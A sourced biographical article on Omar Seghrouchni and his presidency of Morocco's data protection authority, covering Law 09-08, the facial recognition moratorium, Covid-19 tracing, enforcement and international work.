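# Omar Seghrouchni: career and presidency of Morocco's data protection authority

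## Education and career up to the 2018 appointment

Omar Seghrouchni is a Moroccan engineer, former information-systems consultant, and president of Morocco's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de contrôle de la protection des données à caractère personnel (CNDP). King Mohammed VI appointed him on 17 November 2018 and later gave him a second term (CNDP, 2025). By 2018 he had been an ordinary member of the commission for eight years. Before that he had spent about two decades in research and consulting in France and Morocco. He is not to be confused with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, the AI researcher who became Morocco's minister for digital transition.

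### Law 09-08 and the commission

Morocco's personal data law, Law 09-08, dates from 18 February 2009. It resembles the French data protection law of 1978 and the European directive of 1995, and like them it covers any information about an identified or identifiable person, including sound and images. Its duties fall mainly on the data controller, meaning the company, administration, association or person that decides why and how personal data are used. A controller must have a stated and legitimate purpose for collecting data, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep the data only as long as the purpose requires. The people concerned can ask to see their data, have errors corrected and, on legitimate grounds, object to the processing. The law does not cover data handled for national defence and state security, or files that people keep for purely private purposes.

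The law also requires controllers to notify the CNDP or get its permission before they process personal data. For ordinary processing, a controller files a declaration that states the purpose, the kinds of data and people involved, who will receive the data, how long the controller will keep it and whether it will leave the country. Article 12 requires prior authorisation for riskier cases, including sensitive data (such as health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership), genetic data, criminal records, national identity card numbers, the reuse of data for a new purpose, and the linking of files that serve different purposes. A shop would thus declare a list of customers it keeps for deliveries, but would need authorisation to record their identity card numbers as well.

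A system of this kind makes sense where personal data sit in a limited number of files, each with an owner who can describe it on a form. In a special issue on the CNDP, the Moroccan weekly magazine TelQuel argued that data had outgrown both the files and the declaration formalities of fifteen years earlier (*La donnée, nouveau front de souveraineté*, 2026). Reform of the law became one of the subjects of Seghrouchni's presidency.

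TelQuel, citing the CNDP's website, lists the commission's four tasks as informing, advising, inspecting and, where necessary, sanctioning. Advising includes giving the government and parliament opinions on draft laws that affect personal data. During inspections, the commission's agents can demand access to the data and to the documents they need. If they find a breach, the commission can order a controller to block or erase data, forbid the processing, or withdraw the authorisation or declaration receipt that the processing relies on. The fines and prison terms in Law 09-08 are criminal penalties, so a court has to impose them, and the commission's role is to refer the case to the public prosecutor.

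The king appoints all seven members of the commission. He chooses the president without a formal proposal from anyone. Article 32 of the law divides the right to propose the other six members, the commissioners, among the head of government, the president of the House of Representatives and the president of the House of Councillors, parliament's upper chamber. The CNDP statement of January 2025 lists two commissioners under each official. Commissioners do not work at the authority full time. They meet with the president to make its formal decisions, while a permanent staff handles the files.

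The term of office is usually given as five years, renewable once. Seghrouchni joined the commission in August 2010 and was still a member in November 2018, more than eight years later, so either the king renewed his seat around 2015 or the first commissioners stayed on after their terms expired. His official biographies mention no renewal before 2018. If the two-term limit is correct, his second term as president implies that his earlier years as a commissioner did not count towards that limit.

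### Engineering and research

Nearly all public information about Seghrouchni's earlier career comes from short speaker biographies that event organisers published. The fullest is the NDPC's *Omar Seghrouchni*, from the Nigerian data protection authority's website for a meeting of its African counterparts. MWC Kigali's *Omar Seghrouchni*, from a mobile-industry congress in Rwanda, has almost the same wording. Both very probably come from one text, perhaps supplied by the CNDP, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They are consistent on the main dates, though, and press coverage of his appointment does not contradict them.

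Seghrouchni was born in Rabat on 24 October 1962 and received his engineering degree in 1986 from the École Mohammadia d'ingénieurs in the same city. He studied electrical engineering, specialising in automation and industrial computing, according to *Omar Seghrouchni, Président de la CNDP* (2021), which the Euro-Mediterranean University of Fes (UEMF) published when he lectured there. Automation here means designing systems that correct themselves, for example by measuring a temperature, comparing it with a target and adjusting a valve to reduce the difference.

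He continued studying automation in Paris, now combined with mathematics, and received a DEA in 1987 from the university Paris IX-Dauphine and the École des Mines, an engineering school. The DEA (diplôme d'études approfondies) was a one-year postgraduate diploma and the usual route into a doctorate. No doctorate appears in any of his biographies.

Seghrouchni became a research engineer in 1988 at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science and automation. He later headed the real-time computing laboratory at the Institut supérieur d'électronique de Paris (ISEP), an engineering school. The biographies do not give the year he moved to ISEP, or list any research topics or publications from either institution.

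Real-time computing is the part of computer science closest to Seghrouchni's training in automation. It deals with programs that fail if a correct answer comes too late. The computer in a car's anti-lock brakes, for example, has to read the speed of each wheel, work out whether a wheel is about to lock, and release the pressure if so, many times a second. Even if the computer is fast on average, one slow cycle at the wrong moment can cause a skid. Engineers therefore work out the longest time each task could take and set rules for which task gets the processor first when several need it.

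Seghrouchni also holds two master's degrees outside engineering, in diplomacy and strategy and in economic intelligence. The biographies give no dates for them. The NDPC identifies the school that awarded the first only as "ECSR". The second is from the School of Economic Warfare (École de guerre économique) in Paris, which opened in 1997, so he must have taken it around the time he left research or later. In French usage, economic intelligence means collecting and analysing openly available information useful to a company or a state, and protecting one's own information from rivals. The North Africa Post's report on his appointment combined the two degrees into a single master's "in diplomacy and economic intelligence".

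### Consulting from 1998

In 1998 Seghrouchni moved into consulting and information-systems architecture, holding management posts in specialised companies and what MWC Kigali calls "major consulting firms". He led large digital transformation projects for private and public organisations in France and Morocco. UEMF's *Omar Seghrouchni, President of the CNDP* adds that he did so "more broadly in Europe". None of the biographies names an employer, client or project, or mentions a civil service post. His only recorded public office before 2018 is his seat on the CNDP.

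An information-systems architect maps the programs an organisation uses. A bank or a ministry may run hundreds of them, bought or written over decades, and many keep their own record of the same customer or citizen. The map shows what the organisation does, which program supports each activity, which database holds which information, and what passes from one to another. The architect then plans a simpler arrangement, usually by deciding which system will hold the authoritative copy of each kind of data and making the others fetch it from there. Replacing everything at once is rarely possible, so much of the job is choosing the order of the changes and keeping the organisation running meanwhile.

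French practitioners call one version of this work *urbanisation*, by analogy with town planning. They divide an information system into zones and districts and set rules for the traffic between them, so that they can rebuild one part without affecting the others. This is probably the meaning of the odd statement on the UEMF's English page that Seghrouchni accompanied "the different waves of urban planning".

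Judging by what the two jobs involve, this was a useful background for a data protection regulator, perhaps more useful than his research on real-time systems. A declaration under Law 09-08 requires much of the information in an architect's map: what data an organisation holds, for what purpose, and where the data go. The cases that need authorisation include linking separate files, which is often the aim of a transformation project. The biographies do not say why he was chosen for the commission or which of the three officials proposed him.

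The UEMF credits Seghrouchni with developing the concept of "governance of transformations", and the NDPC calls him the concept's leader. Neither defines it, and no text in which he explains it has been found. Taken literally, the phrase would mean how an organisation decides on large changes to its systems and working methods, assigns responsibility for them and checks the results. It is unclear whether he meant more than that.

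### On the first commission, 2010 to 2018

Seghrouchni joined the CNDP in August 2010, when the commission began work under its first president, Said Ihrai. The biographies give no end date for his consulting career. Commissioners serve part time, so he could have continued consulting while on the commission, but there is no record of whether he did.

The first commission turned the new statute, Law 09-08, into working rules partly through deliberations, which are formal decisions on how the law applies to a particular kind of processing. In 2013 it issued one on video surveillance in workplaces and shared private premises, and another on the use of biometric devices, such as fingerprint readers, to control access. The CNDP lists a first activity report covering 2010 to 2013 and then one for each year up to 2016.

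The commission also needed the courts, because only judges could impose the law's criminal penalties, and few of them had probably dealt with data protection before. On 9 May 2014 it held a seminar in Rabat with the Institut supérieur de la magistrature, the school that trains Moroccan judges. According to the CNDP's *Rôle de la justice dans la protection des données personnelles* (2014), the programme covered the legal framework for personal data and the judiciary's role in protecting fundamental rights and freedoms.

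Abroad, the commission first turned to other French-speaking authorities. It belonged to their association, which then had 16 member authorities and 16 observers, and joined the association's discussions at the 36th international conference of data protection authorities in Mauritius in 2014. According to an account on the commission's website (CNDP, 2023), the authorities there discussed closer cooperation and increasingly intrusive technologies. Alongside the conference, the Moroccan delegation also began work with the Belgian authority on a legal framework for cooperation. In 2016, the CNDP hosted the same international conference, now called the Global Privacy Assembly, in Marrakesh.

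Seghrouchni's own contribution to this work is not known. His biographies record only that he was a member, without mentioning any files he handled, deliberations he drafted or positions he took within the commission. A commission that decides as a body leaves few records of what its individual members did, so this gap is not evidence that he was inactive. His public record as a regulator starts only in November 2018, when the king appointed him president.

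## Appointment and first term as president, 2018 to 2023

King Mohammed VI received Seghrouchni on 17 November 2018 and told him to strengthen the CNDP's "mechanisms and means" so that it could keep pace with technical and legal change. The aim was to better protect citizens' rights and personal data, according to the Royal Office statement reported in the North Africa Post's *King Mohammed VI Wants Better Control & Protection of Personal Data*.

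The king also appointed Driss Guerraoui to head the Competition Council that day. According to the North Africa Post's *Economist Driss Guerraoui, New President of the Competition Council*, the king told Guerraoui to ensure that the council worked independently and neutrally. His reported instruction to Seghrouchni concerns capacity and does not mention independence. This difference may follow from the law, since the Royal Office described the Competition Council as independent under the constitution and statute.

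If his first term as president lasted the usual five years, it ended in November 2023. The CNDP statement of January 2025 gives no date for the renewal.

On 28 May 2019 Morocco joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. By that November Seghrouchni was presenting a draft replacement for Law 09-08 to Morocco's children's parliament, according to *Le projet de loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel* (2019), a report by the state news agency MAP.

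### The second post, at the CDAI

Under Article 22 of Law 31-13, the president of the CNDP also chairs the Commission du droit d'accès à l'information (CDAI). The law, promulgated on 22 February 2018, gives citizens and legally resident foreigners a right to information that public bodies hold, and the CDAI oversees this right.

Someone who wants a ministry's figures on a programme, for example, files a request with the ministry, which has 20 working days to answer and can extend this by another 20. If the ministry refuses or does not reply, the applicant complains first to the ministry and then to the CDAI, and can finally go to an administrative court. The CDAI can investigate, but it can only recommend that the ministry release the information. It has a chair and nine other members. Some come from the administration, some are appointed by the heads of the two chambers of parliament, and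 the rest come from four public institutions (including the national archives and the human rights council) and one association.

Having one person chair both the CNDP and the CDAI makes some sense, because requests for public documents often involve personal data and the two commissions could otherwise contradict each other. However, *Le Maroc* (2026), an analysis of Law 31-13 by the human rights organisation Centre pour le droit et la démocratie, objects to the arrangement. The king appoints the CNDP's president directly, so the organisation does not consider the CDAI's chair independent. It also wants the CDAI to have binding powers.

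The analysis also quotes a criticism of Seghrouchni's own conduct, from Said Essoulami's October 2025 report for the Centre for Media Freedom. Essoulami wrote that the CDAI's members had approved internal rules, but that the president had neither sent them to the General Secretariat of the Government, which reviews draft legal texts, nor put them on the commission's website. Law 31-13 requires the rules to be published in the official bulletin. No public reply from Seghrouchni has been found.

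He discussed running both commissions in an interview with MAP. The published text is undated, but he described a Covid-19 tracing app as a government plan still awaiting the CNDP's opinion, which places the interview between April 2020, when the plan became public, and 10 May, when the CNDP approved the app. He said the pandemic had sped up the work of both commissions without changing their remits. His priority was "digital confidence", meaning that people must be able to trust online services before society moves onto them. He said "there is a lot of work to be done" on access to information, and he wanted people who do not use digital services to have the same access as those who do.

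### The facial recognition moratorium

On 30 August 2019 the CNDP announced that it would not authorise any use of facial recognition for seven months from 2 September. Its decision, *Délibération n° D-194-2019 du 30/08/2019 relative à un moratoire* (2019), covers both authentication and identification. Authentication compares a face with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches for a face among many and can be used to name strangers in a crowd. The CNDP's reasons included the loss of anonymity and the large-scale use of sensitive data. It planned to consult public bodies, companies, civil society and experts during the pause, then write rules.

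According to Biometric Update's *Morocco places moratorium on facial recognition, California limits police use*, the moratorium applied to public and private organisations but apparently did not affect systems already in use. In many cases it probably did not cover police use either; the CNDP itself cited the defence and security exemption in Law 09-08. The question of cameras in public places returned in 2025 with a project for Moroccan cities, which Zouiten (2025) covered in *Morocco’s Data Protection Authority to Examine Privacy Concerns in Video Surveillance*.

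On 26 March 2020, shortly before the moratorium was due to expire, the CNDP extended it to 31 December. It acknowledged in *Délibération n°D-97-2020* (2020) that it had not been able to settle all the rules through its hearings. Companies had meanwhile been asking for permission to use the technology, and Morocco had declared a Covid-19 state of emergency. The extension was therefore looser than the original and allowed trials case by case. In its accompanying communiqué (2020), the CNDP promised to study immediately and favourably anything that could reduce the health risk.

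On 23 April the commission made an exception for banks and payment institutions, letting them use facial recognition for remote accounts if each applied for prior authorisation. On 29 July it made the same exception for welfare institutions that need proof that a beneficiary is still alive. Biometric Update reported that each institution again had to file its own request.

On 30 December 2020, after sixteen months, the CNDP replaced the moratorium with a general rule and resumed issuing authorisations, now with explicit conditions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNDP Deliberation No. D-195-EUS/2020*, organisations may use facial recognition with the CNDP's prior authorisation, subject to conditions that include an assessment of proportionality, meaning whether the purpose justifies the intrusion. The moratorium looks more like a way to hold back private face databases until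 the state had an alternative to offer than a step towards a ban.

The commission made these decisions. Its deliberations of March, April and July 2020 name four members besides Seghrouchni, two of whom, Driss Belmahi and Brahim Bouabid, acted as rapporteurs. The law provides for six commissioners, and the texts do not explain why only four appear. They also do not give Seghrouchni's own view of facial recognition.

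### A national trusted third party

The alternative was a national trusted third party, a service that confirms a person's identity so that other organisations do not have to collect the data themselves. If a bank runs its own facial recognition for customers who open accounts from home, it has to keep data about their faces, and so does every insurer or phone company that does the same. If that data leaks, customers cannot change their faces as they would a password. With a trusted third party, one institution holds the reference data and tells the bank whether the person matches the claimed identity.

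The CNDP proposed such a system in its March 2020 deliberation and suggested building it on the new electronic identity card. It had strong reservations about service providers creating their own biometric databases, some of them hosted abroad. It also asked the authorities to verify suppliers' assurances that they kept no biometric data after the comparison. In April it used the bank exception to promote the idea. *Délibération n°D-108-EUS/2020* (2020) required a bank that wanted facial recognition to commit to using the national system once it existed, and to design its software for an easy switch.

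In July 2020 the CNDP also recommended that each sector use separate identifiers for people, in *Délibération n°D-120-2020 du 08/07/2020 relative à l’architecture des identifiants* (2020). If every office and company uses the same number for a person, anyone who obtains two files can join them. A single number could still link the separate identifiers, but the state would keep it secret and protect it by tokenisation, which replaces it with a substitute. The commission accepted that social programmes and state security might need this link. It was responding partly to a bill on social support and national registers, and had already warned that adopting a single public identifier without a reasoned debate would be a serious step.

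The national police, the Direction générale de la sûreté nationale (DGSN), built the platform, since it also runs the identity card. On 31 March 2022 the DGSN authorised the CNDP to use the card's technical functions on its own online platforms, then in development. The CNDP (2022) described itself as the first public institution with that permission. According to the CNDP's *Signature d’une convention tripartite sur l’exploitation de l’identité numérique* (2024), the ministry for youth, culture and communication later joined to check applicants for its youth pass and artist's card, under an agreement that Seghrouchni also signed.

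This design reduces the number of biometric databases, but it involves the police in everyday online services. The commission had recommended that no single body hold both the data used to authenticate people and data on how they use a service. A log of identity checks is similar to the second kind of data, because it shows which services a person has used. Neither announcement says whether the DGSN keeps such a log or who would inspect it.

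### Covid-19 tracing and the health pass

The CNDP learned from the press in April 2020 that the government wanted a contact-tracing app. The plan raised fears of a surveillance state in Morocco. Morocco World News' *COVID-19 Tracking Apps Spark Controversy Over Personal Data Protection* described the same worry outside Morocco, that an emergency tool would stay in use after the emergency ended. Seghrouchni told MAP that the public reaction was "proof of the dynamics of our society".

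The commission responded in a communiqué on 16 April. The CNDP (2020) praised the health and interior ministries for acting early, but argued that the app would fail if people did not trust it enough to install it. It therefore recommended that use be voluntary, that the data be deleted when the emergency ended, and that the administration avoid "black box" software it did not fully control. It also wanted the government to share or even publish the code so that citizens could audit it, and invoked Law 31-13, which Seghrouchni's other commission oversees, to support this.

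When two users of the app, Wiqaytna ("our protection"), came close to each other, their phones exchanged encrypted, anonymous information over Bluetooth. If one of them tested positive within the next 21 days, the app notified the other, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Morocco Launches COVID-19 Tracking Mobile Application* explained. The CNDP called this tracing and distinguished it from tracking by GPS, which records where people go.

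The commission received the Wiqaytna file on 27 April and approved it on Sunday 10 May, in a special session. According to the CNDP (2020), the approval assumed, among other things, voluntary use, no tracking, restricted access and no reuse of the data for other purposes. The commission would re-examine the app if any of these assumptions ceased to hold. It accepted a commitment to make the code accessible for audit and verification, which was less than it had suggested in April. It also promised a detailed report and a committee of experts whose first job would be to check Wiqaytna.

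On 8 June the committee was still being formed, according to the first issue of a new CNDP bulletin (2020). An unsigned article in the same issue called installing and using Wiqaytna "un acte citoyen", a civic act. This was an awkward endorsement from a regulator that had undertaken to monitor the app, although a tracing app does need many users to be useful. In a signed editorial, Seghrouchni argued that respect for privacy is a Moroccan tradition rather than a modern import, and that data protection is integral to digital technology rather than an extra.

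In the bulletin, the CNDP called its own delays in handling files unacceptable and promised to publish average processing times from 1 July. It had received 1,675 complaints in 2019 and another 734 in 2020 by the time Morocco World News (2020) reported on the bulletin.

In October 2021 the government began using a health pass to control entry to buildings and other places. After another special meeting, the CNDP (2021) found the checking app proportionate because scanning the Moroccan QR code showed only what was already printed on the pass and contacted no server, so it left no trace of people's movements. The commission asked for proper legal notices and for screenshots to be blocked so that door staff could not keep copies. It also took seriously people's objection to showing door staff their identity card numbers, and suggested a separate number for the pass.

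Many people had complained of the short notice. The CNDP, which Seghrouchni chaired, said that advance information was outside its remit and that the CDAI, which he also chaired, would comment on it within days.

### DATA-TIKA

The CNDP launched DATA-TIKA, from the Arabic for "trust in data", on 9 July 2020, with separate versions for companies, public institutions and associations. The original plan, described in the CNDP's *Mise en place des Programmes DATA-TIKA* (2020), went beyond help with paperwork. Members were to hold workshops with the commission and write a report on how to build a data economy, how to use existing data while protecting privacy, and where to draw the line between private and public life. This would let the commission learn from practice as well as explain the law.

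Later agreements look more like ordinary compliance support. The health ministry signed a four-year agreement on 26 August 2021, and the CNDP (2021) listed medical research, telemedicine, genomic information and simpler compliance procedures among its subjects. The social security fund, CNSS, followed on 6 January 2022, according to MAP. Cape Verde's data protection authority joined the programme in January 2026, extending it beyond Morocco (CNDP, 2026).

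In July 2021, after videos from inside prisons had circulated, the CNDP contacted the prison administration about the videos' conflict with Law 09-08 and proposed that it join the DATA-TIKA programme. The administration agreed. The CNDP (2021) announced the agreement without mentioning an inspection or a sanction. This approach may have been the quickest way to change the habits of an institution with little experience of the law. But the CNDP had responded to a possible breach with a partnership, and its announcement set no targets for judging the result.

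### Work abroad

In October and November 2019, the CNDP publicly pressed Facebook to keep the data of people in Morocco only in countries whose data protection the commission considered adequate. The CNDP (2019) extended this demand to data generated by people's use of Facebook's services. The outcome is unclear.

The first commission's contacts with other regulators had been largely French-speaking, and the main change under Seghrouchni was a larger role in Africa. The Network of African Data Protection Authorities (NADPA-RAPDP) was created in September 2016, before his presidency. By its general assembly in Ouagadougou on 11 May 2023, it had 21 member authorities and three observers, and its permanent secretariat was in Rabat, with the CNDP's telephone number, according to the French communiqué from NADPA-RAPDP (2023). The date the CNDP took on the secretariat is not public. It was probably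 some time before the assembly, because the English version of the agenda from NADPA-RAPDP (2023) included approval of the secretariat's activity report. The network's presidency went to Niger's authority. NADPA-RAPDP has since grown to more than 30 authorities and observers.

When Seghrouchni lectured in Fez on 15 October 2021 about the personal data of people with disabilities, members of a delegation of African authorities accompanied him, according to UEMF's *Protection of personal data, the subject of the conference* (2021). He had spoken at a virtual Madrid meeting of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) on privacy regulation on 17 May 2021. He returned for its European congress in 2023, where the session listed by the IAPP dealt with data protection challenges and new legal frameworks in Africa.

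## The second term: staffing, sanctions and criticism of the authority

The exact date of Seghrouchni's renewal is unclear. On 24 January 2025 the commission announced six new commissioners, and its communiqué mentioned only in passing that the king had given the president a second term (CNDP, 2025). When an interviewer for a quarterly legal and tax bulletin then asked about his "recent" renewal, Seghrouchni replied that it had come more than a year earlier (Lettre d'Artemis, *Perspectives stratégiques pour renforcer la protection et la conformité des données personnelles*, 2025). The issue is for the first quarter of 2025, so the renewal came by early 2024 at the latest, which fits a first term of the usual five years.

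The head of government proposed Abdelaziz Amraoui and Majid Lahlou as commissioners. The president of the House of Representatives proposed Zakaria Oulad and Fatima Saadi, and the president of the House of Councillors proposed Lahcen Madi and Mohamed Bouden. These six replaced all the previous commissioners at once, so Seghrouchni was probably the only member with long experience of the commission's decisions.

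Commissioners can hold other posts. Lahlou is inspector general of the agriculture ministry, according to TelQuel, so he sits on a body that has to supervise his own ministry. The ministry joined DATA-TIKA in April 2026, according to a CNDP news list (2026), but nothing suggests that he influenced the agreement.

### Staff and slow files

Seghrouchni told Lettre d'Artemis that the CNDP had grown from 14 staff in 2018 to nearly 70 in early 2025. He hoped for at least 200 in 2027, which he described as enough to do "a minimum" in each area of its work. In April 2026 he told TelQuel that the team still had to grow, but gave no new figure. He listed the team's employment statute and the authority's budget among his priorities.

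Companies complained that the CNDP was slow to process their declarations and requests for authorisation. Seghrouchni said in the 2025 interview, "They are right." He attributed the delays to a lack of resources and said he could not ask more of the existing staff. He gave no processing times, although the CNDP had promised in 2020 to publish averages.

The staff shortage is a believable explanation, since the number of files grows as more services go online. But the CNDP chose to take on some of the work. Its staff help controllers prepare their files for free, which the law does not require. Seghrouchni told TelQuel that this could not last, and compared it to the tax office drawing up companies' accounts for them. He wanted data protection officers, either employed by one organisation or shared between several, to take over the work.

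He also spread the staff widely. Asked in 2025 whether the CNDP should concentrate on certain sectors, he said setting priorities was imperative. He then listed work with the police, several ministries, doctors, pharmacists, lawyers, notaries, hotels, restaurants and car-hire firms, and said that working on one front at a time was "a mark of conservatism". This approach is hard to reconcile with setting priorities, and with a staff of 70 it probably means slow progress on most of them.

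### Teaching first, sanctions later

The interviewer told Seghrouchni that the CNDP had favoured teaching over punishment, although Law 09-08 provided fairly heavy penalties. Seghrouchni replied that the penalties were not heavy by international standards and were not yet a deterrent. For comparison, fines under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

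His longer-term aim was accountability, under which each controller would keep a register of its data processing, much as it keeps financial accounts, and answer for it when the CNDP inspected. This would remove much of the paperwork that causes the delays. But the CNDP would no longer examine projects in advance, so it might learn of a harmful one only after it was running. Companies would also have little reason to keep honest registers if they expected neither inspections nor serious penalties. Seghrouchni therefore wanted to raise awareness and strengthen the penalties before making the change, which he expected "in a few months or years".

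In early 2025 Seghrouchni promised more inspections, which do not require a new statute, and said he would multiply sanctions and refer cases to the public prosecutor whenever necessary. He argued that sanctions now made sense because the CNDP had spent years teaching people the law. Stronger penalties do require a new statute, and the amended law had only reached the General Secretariat of the Government by 22 November 2026, according to Hespress' *المغرب يستعد لضبط معالجة المعطيات الشخصية بالتقنيات الحديثة* (2026).

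This argument has some merit. In 2018 the CNDP had 14 staff and could have pursued only a handful of offenders, many of whom had probably never heard of the law. But Seghrouchni named no test for when people knew enough. Law 09-08 was already 16 years old, and his evidence of progress was that even those who broke it had started to talk about data protection. Meanwhile, companies that complied early bore a cost that competitors avoided by waiting. He also rejected the interviewer's suggestion of a label for compliant companies, comparing it to giving a sweet to every driver who stops at a red light.

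He expected sanctions to make the most difference among smaller companies. He said that telecoms operators generally complied and that the CNDP had made good progress with large firms.

The promise also had precedents. In December 2022, after a series of reported leaks, the commission issued a statement on inspections and sanctions. CNDP's *Fuite de données à caractère personnel* (2022) explained that the commission contacts the controller as soon as it learns of a leak. A month later, CNDP's *عدم إشعار اللجنة الوطنية لمراقبة حماية المعطيات ذات الطابع الشخصي* (2023) listed what can lead the commission's sworn agents to inspect an organisation, including complaints, press reports, information from other institutions, and irregularities that staff notice in a controller's notification.

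It is hard to tell how far the CNDP has kept the promise. TelQuel's 2026 supplement on the authority lists inspections among Seghrouchni's priorities but gives no figures for inspections, sanctions or referrals. The CNDP mostly publicises partnerships and training. On 13 November 2025 Seghrouchni signed an agreement with the employers' confederation CGEM, which the CNDP (2025) called more than a formality. The authority's news list for April to October 2026 also includes agreements with farming bodies, a meeting with the bailiffs' professional order and awareness work with young people. In October 2026 the CNDP agreed with a technology institute to train 20,000 young Moroccans in data privacy (Faouzi, 2026).

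The CNDP may have inspected organisations or referred cases without announcing them, so a news list may not include all of its enforcement. Unannounced enforcement would do little to deter other companies, however, because they would not hear of the penalties.

### Public bodies and the CNSS leak

The same interviewer observed that public bodies often depart from rules that bind everyone else. Seghrouchni asked whether an ambulance driver may use the siren and run a red light to take his son to school. He said that the law applied to public and private bodies alike, and that any exception had to be written into a law. He added that the security services were "the first to respect the law". Outsiders can hardly check that last claim, because the law exempts defence and security.

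He was less confident about relations with the rest of the administration. He said cooperation with some bodies was excellent, but with others one had to "work, smile and move forward". The CNDP also depends on public bodies as partners. For example, it was working on genomic data with the police, the Gendarmerie and the armed forces, and a group of experts under its auspices produced 17 recommendations on the subject between 2022 and 2025. This makes sanctioning a public body more awkward, because the CNDP may need that body's cooperation on its next project, but it does not prove that the CNDP has been lenient.

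The social security fund, CNSS, was also a partner through DATA-TIKA. On 8 April 2025, a group calling itself Jabaroot DZ, apparently Algerian hackers, published data from the fund and the employment ministry on Telegram, according to L'Economiste's *Massive Private Data Breach* (2025). Morocco World News reported that the leak may have exposed nearly 2 million employees of about 500,000 businesses. The CNSS confirmed the attacks but said the leaked documents were "often false, inaccurate or truncated".

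The government's spokesman called the attacks "criminal" and said the judicial authorities had been notified, according to Yabiladi (2025). The anti-corruption organisation Transparency Maroc expressed "profound concern", and teiss' *Moroccan watchdog condemns government's handling of massive CNSS data leak* (2025) presented this as condemning the government's response.

The CNDP warned people against using the leaked data. According to MCG24's *The CNDP warns about the risks associated with personal data leaks*, it reminded them that any processing of personal data requires the informed consent of the person concerned or another basis in Law 09-08, and it invoked its powers under Article 30 of that law. An employer who looked up a job applicant's salary in the leaked files, for instance, would be breaking the law.

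The warning was sensible, since nobody could recall the files. The fund's own responsibility was a harder matter for the CNDP. The government was waiting for an audit by the state's information security directorate, which was best placed to establish how the attackers got in. A data protection authority can investigate other questions, such as whether the fund kept more data than it needed and who had access to it. It is unclear whether the CNDP inspected the CNSS or sought any penalty against it. The case was an obvious one for the tougher approach Seghrouchni had announced only weeks or months earlier, and it involved a public body his staff had already been advising.

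### Cameras in Moroccan cities

A plan to install surveillance cameras capable of facial recognition in Moroccan cities had caused a public argument by early 2025. The CNDP published an opinion and called for a wider discussion. It had authorised facial recognition case by case since its moratorium on the technology ended in 2020, but the law's security exemption may cover police-run cameras.

Seghrouchni told Lettre d'Artemis that citizens had to have guarantees for their privacy, whether they came from Law 09-08, a separate law on public order, or a new commission under the Interior Ministry. He said it was up to the legislature to define everyone's rights and duties, and that "everything suggests" the result would reassure citizens.

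Seghrouchni was right that it is parliament's job to close the gap in the law, but it matters who supervises the cameras. The Interior Ministry is responsible for public order, so a commission under its authority would be checking a system that serves the ministry's own purposes. The CNDP's members at least do not answer to the ministry. As head of the data protection authority, Seghrouchni made a large concession by calling the choice of supervisor unimportant, and he made it before parliament had a text to debate.

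Zakaria Oulad, one of the new commissioners, wrote about "smart cities" in TelQuel's supplement. He argued that the data controller is hard to identify because a city's sensors and platforms often belong to a chain of private contractors, and that it is late to ask who may see which data once the equipment is running. He wanted cities to carry out a data protection impact assessment first, to study the risks to people and ways to reduce them. He wrote that no smart-city contract specification in Morocco required one.

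Oulad said the CNDP was preparing rules for smart cities and that in November 2023 Agadir had become the first municipality to join DATA-TIKA. His proposal would give the authority a say before a city buys its equipment, but it would not by itself settle who oversees cameras that the police control.

### The press-card dispute

In December 2025 the CNDP was drawn into a dispute when critics asked why the names of journalists holding professional press cards had not been published. Younes Moujahid, president of the provisional commission then managing the affairs of the Moroccan press, said in a video that publication raised data protection concerns. He added that the CNDP had not objected when consulted, and that a "media company" he did not name had blocked the list, according to Yabiladi's *Moroccan CNDP clarifies stance on press card publication controversy*.

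On 15 December the CNDP (2025) denied any responsibility, saying that publishing the press card list was outside its legal remit and that it had already stated it did not oppose publication. Yabiladi's *PJD questions press card list publication in Morocco* reported that a member of parliament from the Islamist party PJD then asked the communication minister in writing which authority was responsible.

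A member of the provisional commission also responded, in a personal capacity. Neither the CNDP's answer of 22 December nor Yabiladi's *Moroccan data protection committee clarifies role amid press sector controversy* names or quotes him. Judging by the CNDP's answer, he complained that no commissioner had received him when he went there. He also seems to have objected to the steps it asked for before a file could be submitted, and perhaps to its interest in the list itself.

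In *Démenti et clarification* (2025), the CNDP replied that receiving visitors is the job of its administrative staff, not its part-time commissioners. It said that its help before filing was voluntary and that controllers regularly thanked it for this. It also said that it examined how an organisation collected, secured and stored a list, and never assessed the worth of the names on it. The National Press Council had since appointed another contact, who completed the compliance process.

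The reply is convincing about the commissioners, because Law 09-08 does set the authority up this way. It is less convincing about the help before filing, because a legally voluntary step can still feel compulsory to an applicant who needs the authority's approval, particularly when files move slowly.

The reply ended by warning that the CNDP would take the matter to the public prosecutor if it established bad faith. The warning was out of proportion to a dispute over who had received whom. It was also hard to reconcile with Seghrouchni's other post, overseeing access to information at the CDAI. Both December statements carry the CDAI's web and email addresses, yet neither discusses whether the access law is relevant to the list.

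### International posts and the request to the EU

In early 2025 Seghrouchni listed three international roles held by the CNDP rather than by him personally. The CNDP was one of eight members of the executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly, the largest global group of data protection authorities. It also provided the permanent secretariat of the African network NADPA-RAPDP and held the presidency of a network of authorities from Islamic countries. It is unclear whether it still held all three roles at the end of 2026.

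The CNDP has remained active in Africa. In January 2026 it met the data protection authorities of Niger, Mali, Chad and Burkina Faso in Marrakech for the second meeting of a Morocco–Sahel network. According to the CNDP (2026), the network dates from a first meeting in July 2024 in Dakhla, in Moroccan-controlled Western Sahara. In May 2026 the CNDP signed a memorandum of understanding with Nigeria's authority.

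The European Union has been much slower to grant recognition. The European Commission can declare that a country outside the EU protects personal data adequately, which allows European companies to send data there without further safeguards. Without such a decision, a French company that uses a Moroccan call centre generally has to rely on standard contract clauses or similar arrangements. This matters to Morocco's outsourcing industry, which handles the data of many European customers.

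Seghrouchni told Lettre d'Artemis that Morocco had applied soon after the CNDP began work. The EU first postponed the request until the GDPR was in place. When Morocco raised it again, the EU replied that countries recognised under the old rules would come first. By early 2025 the two sides were back in informal talks. Seghrouchni called the matter economic and political as well as technical, and was confident that it could receive the same priority as immigration.

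Adequacy would also limit where Morocco could send the data. Seghrouchni wanted the country to be a hub between Europe and Africa, but told TelQuel that it could not receive data from a region with adequate protection and send them on to one without it. The hub would therefore depend partly on the laws of Morocco's African partners, which gives the CNDP a practical reason for its work with their authorities.

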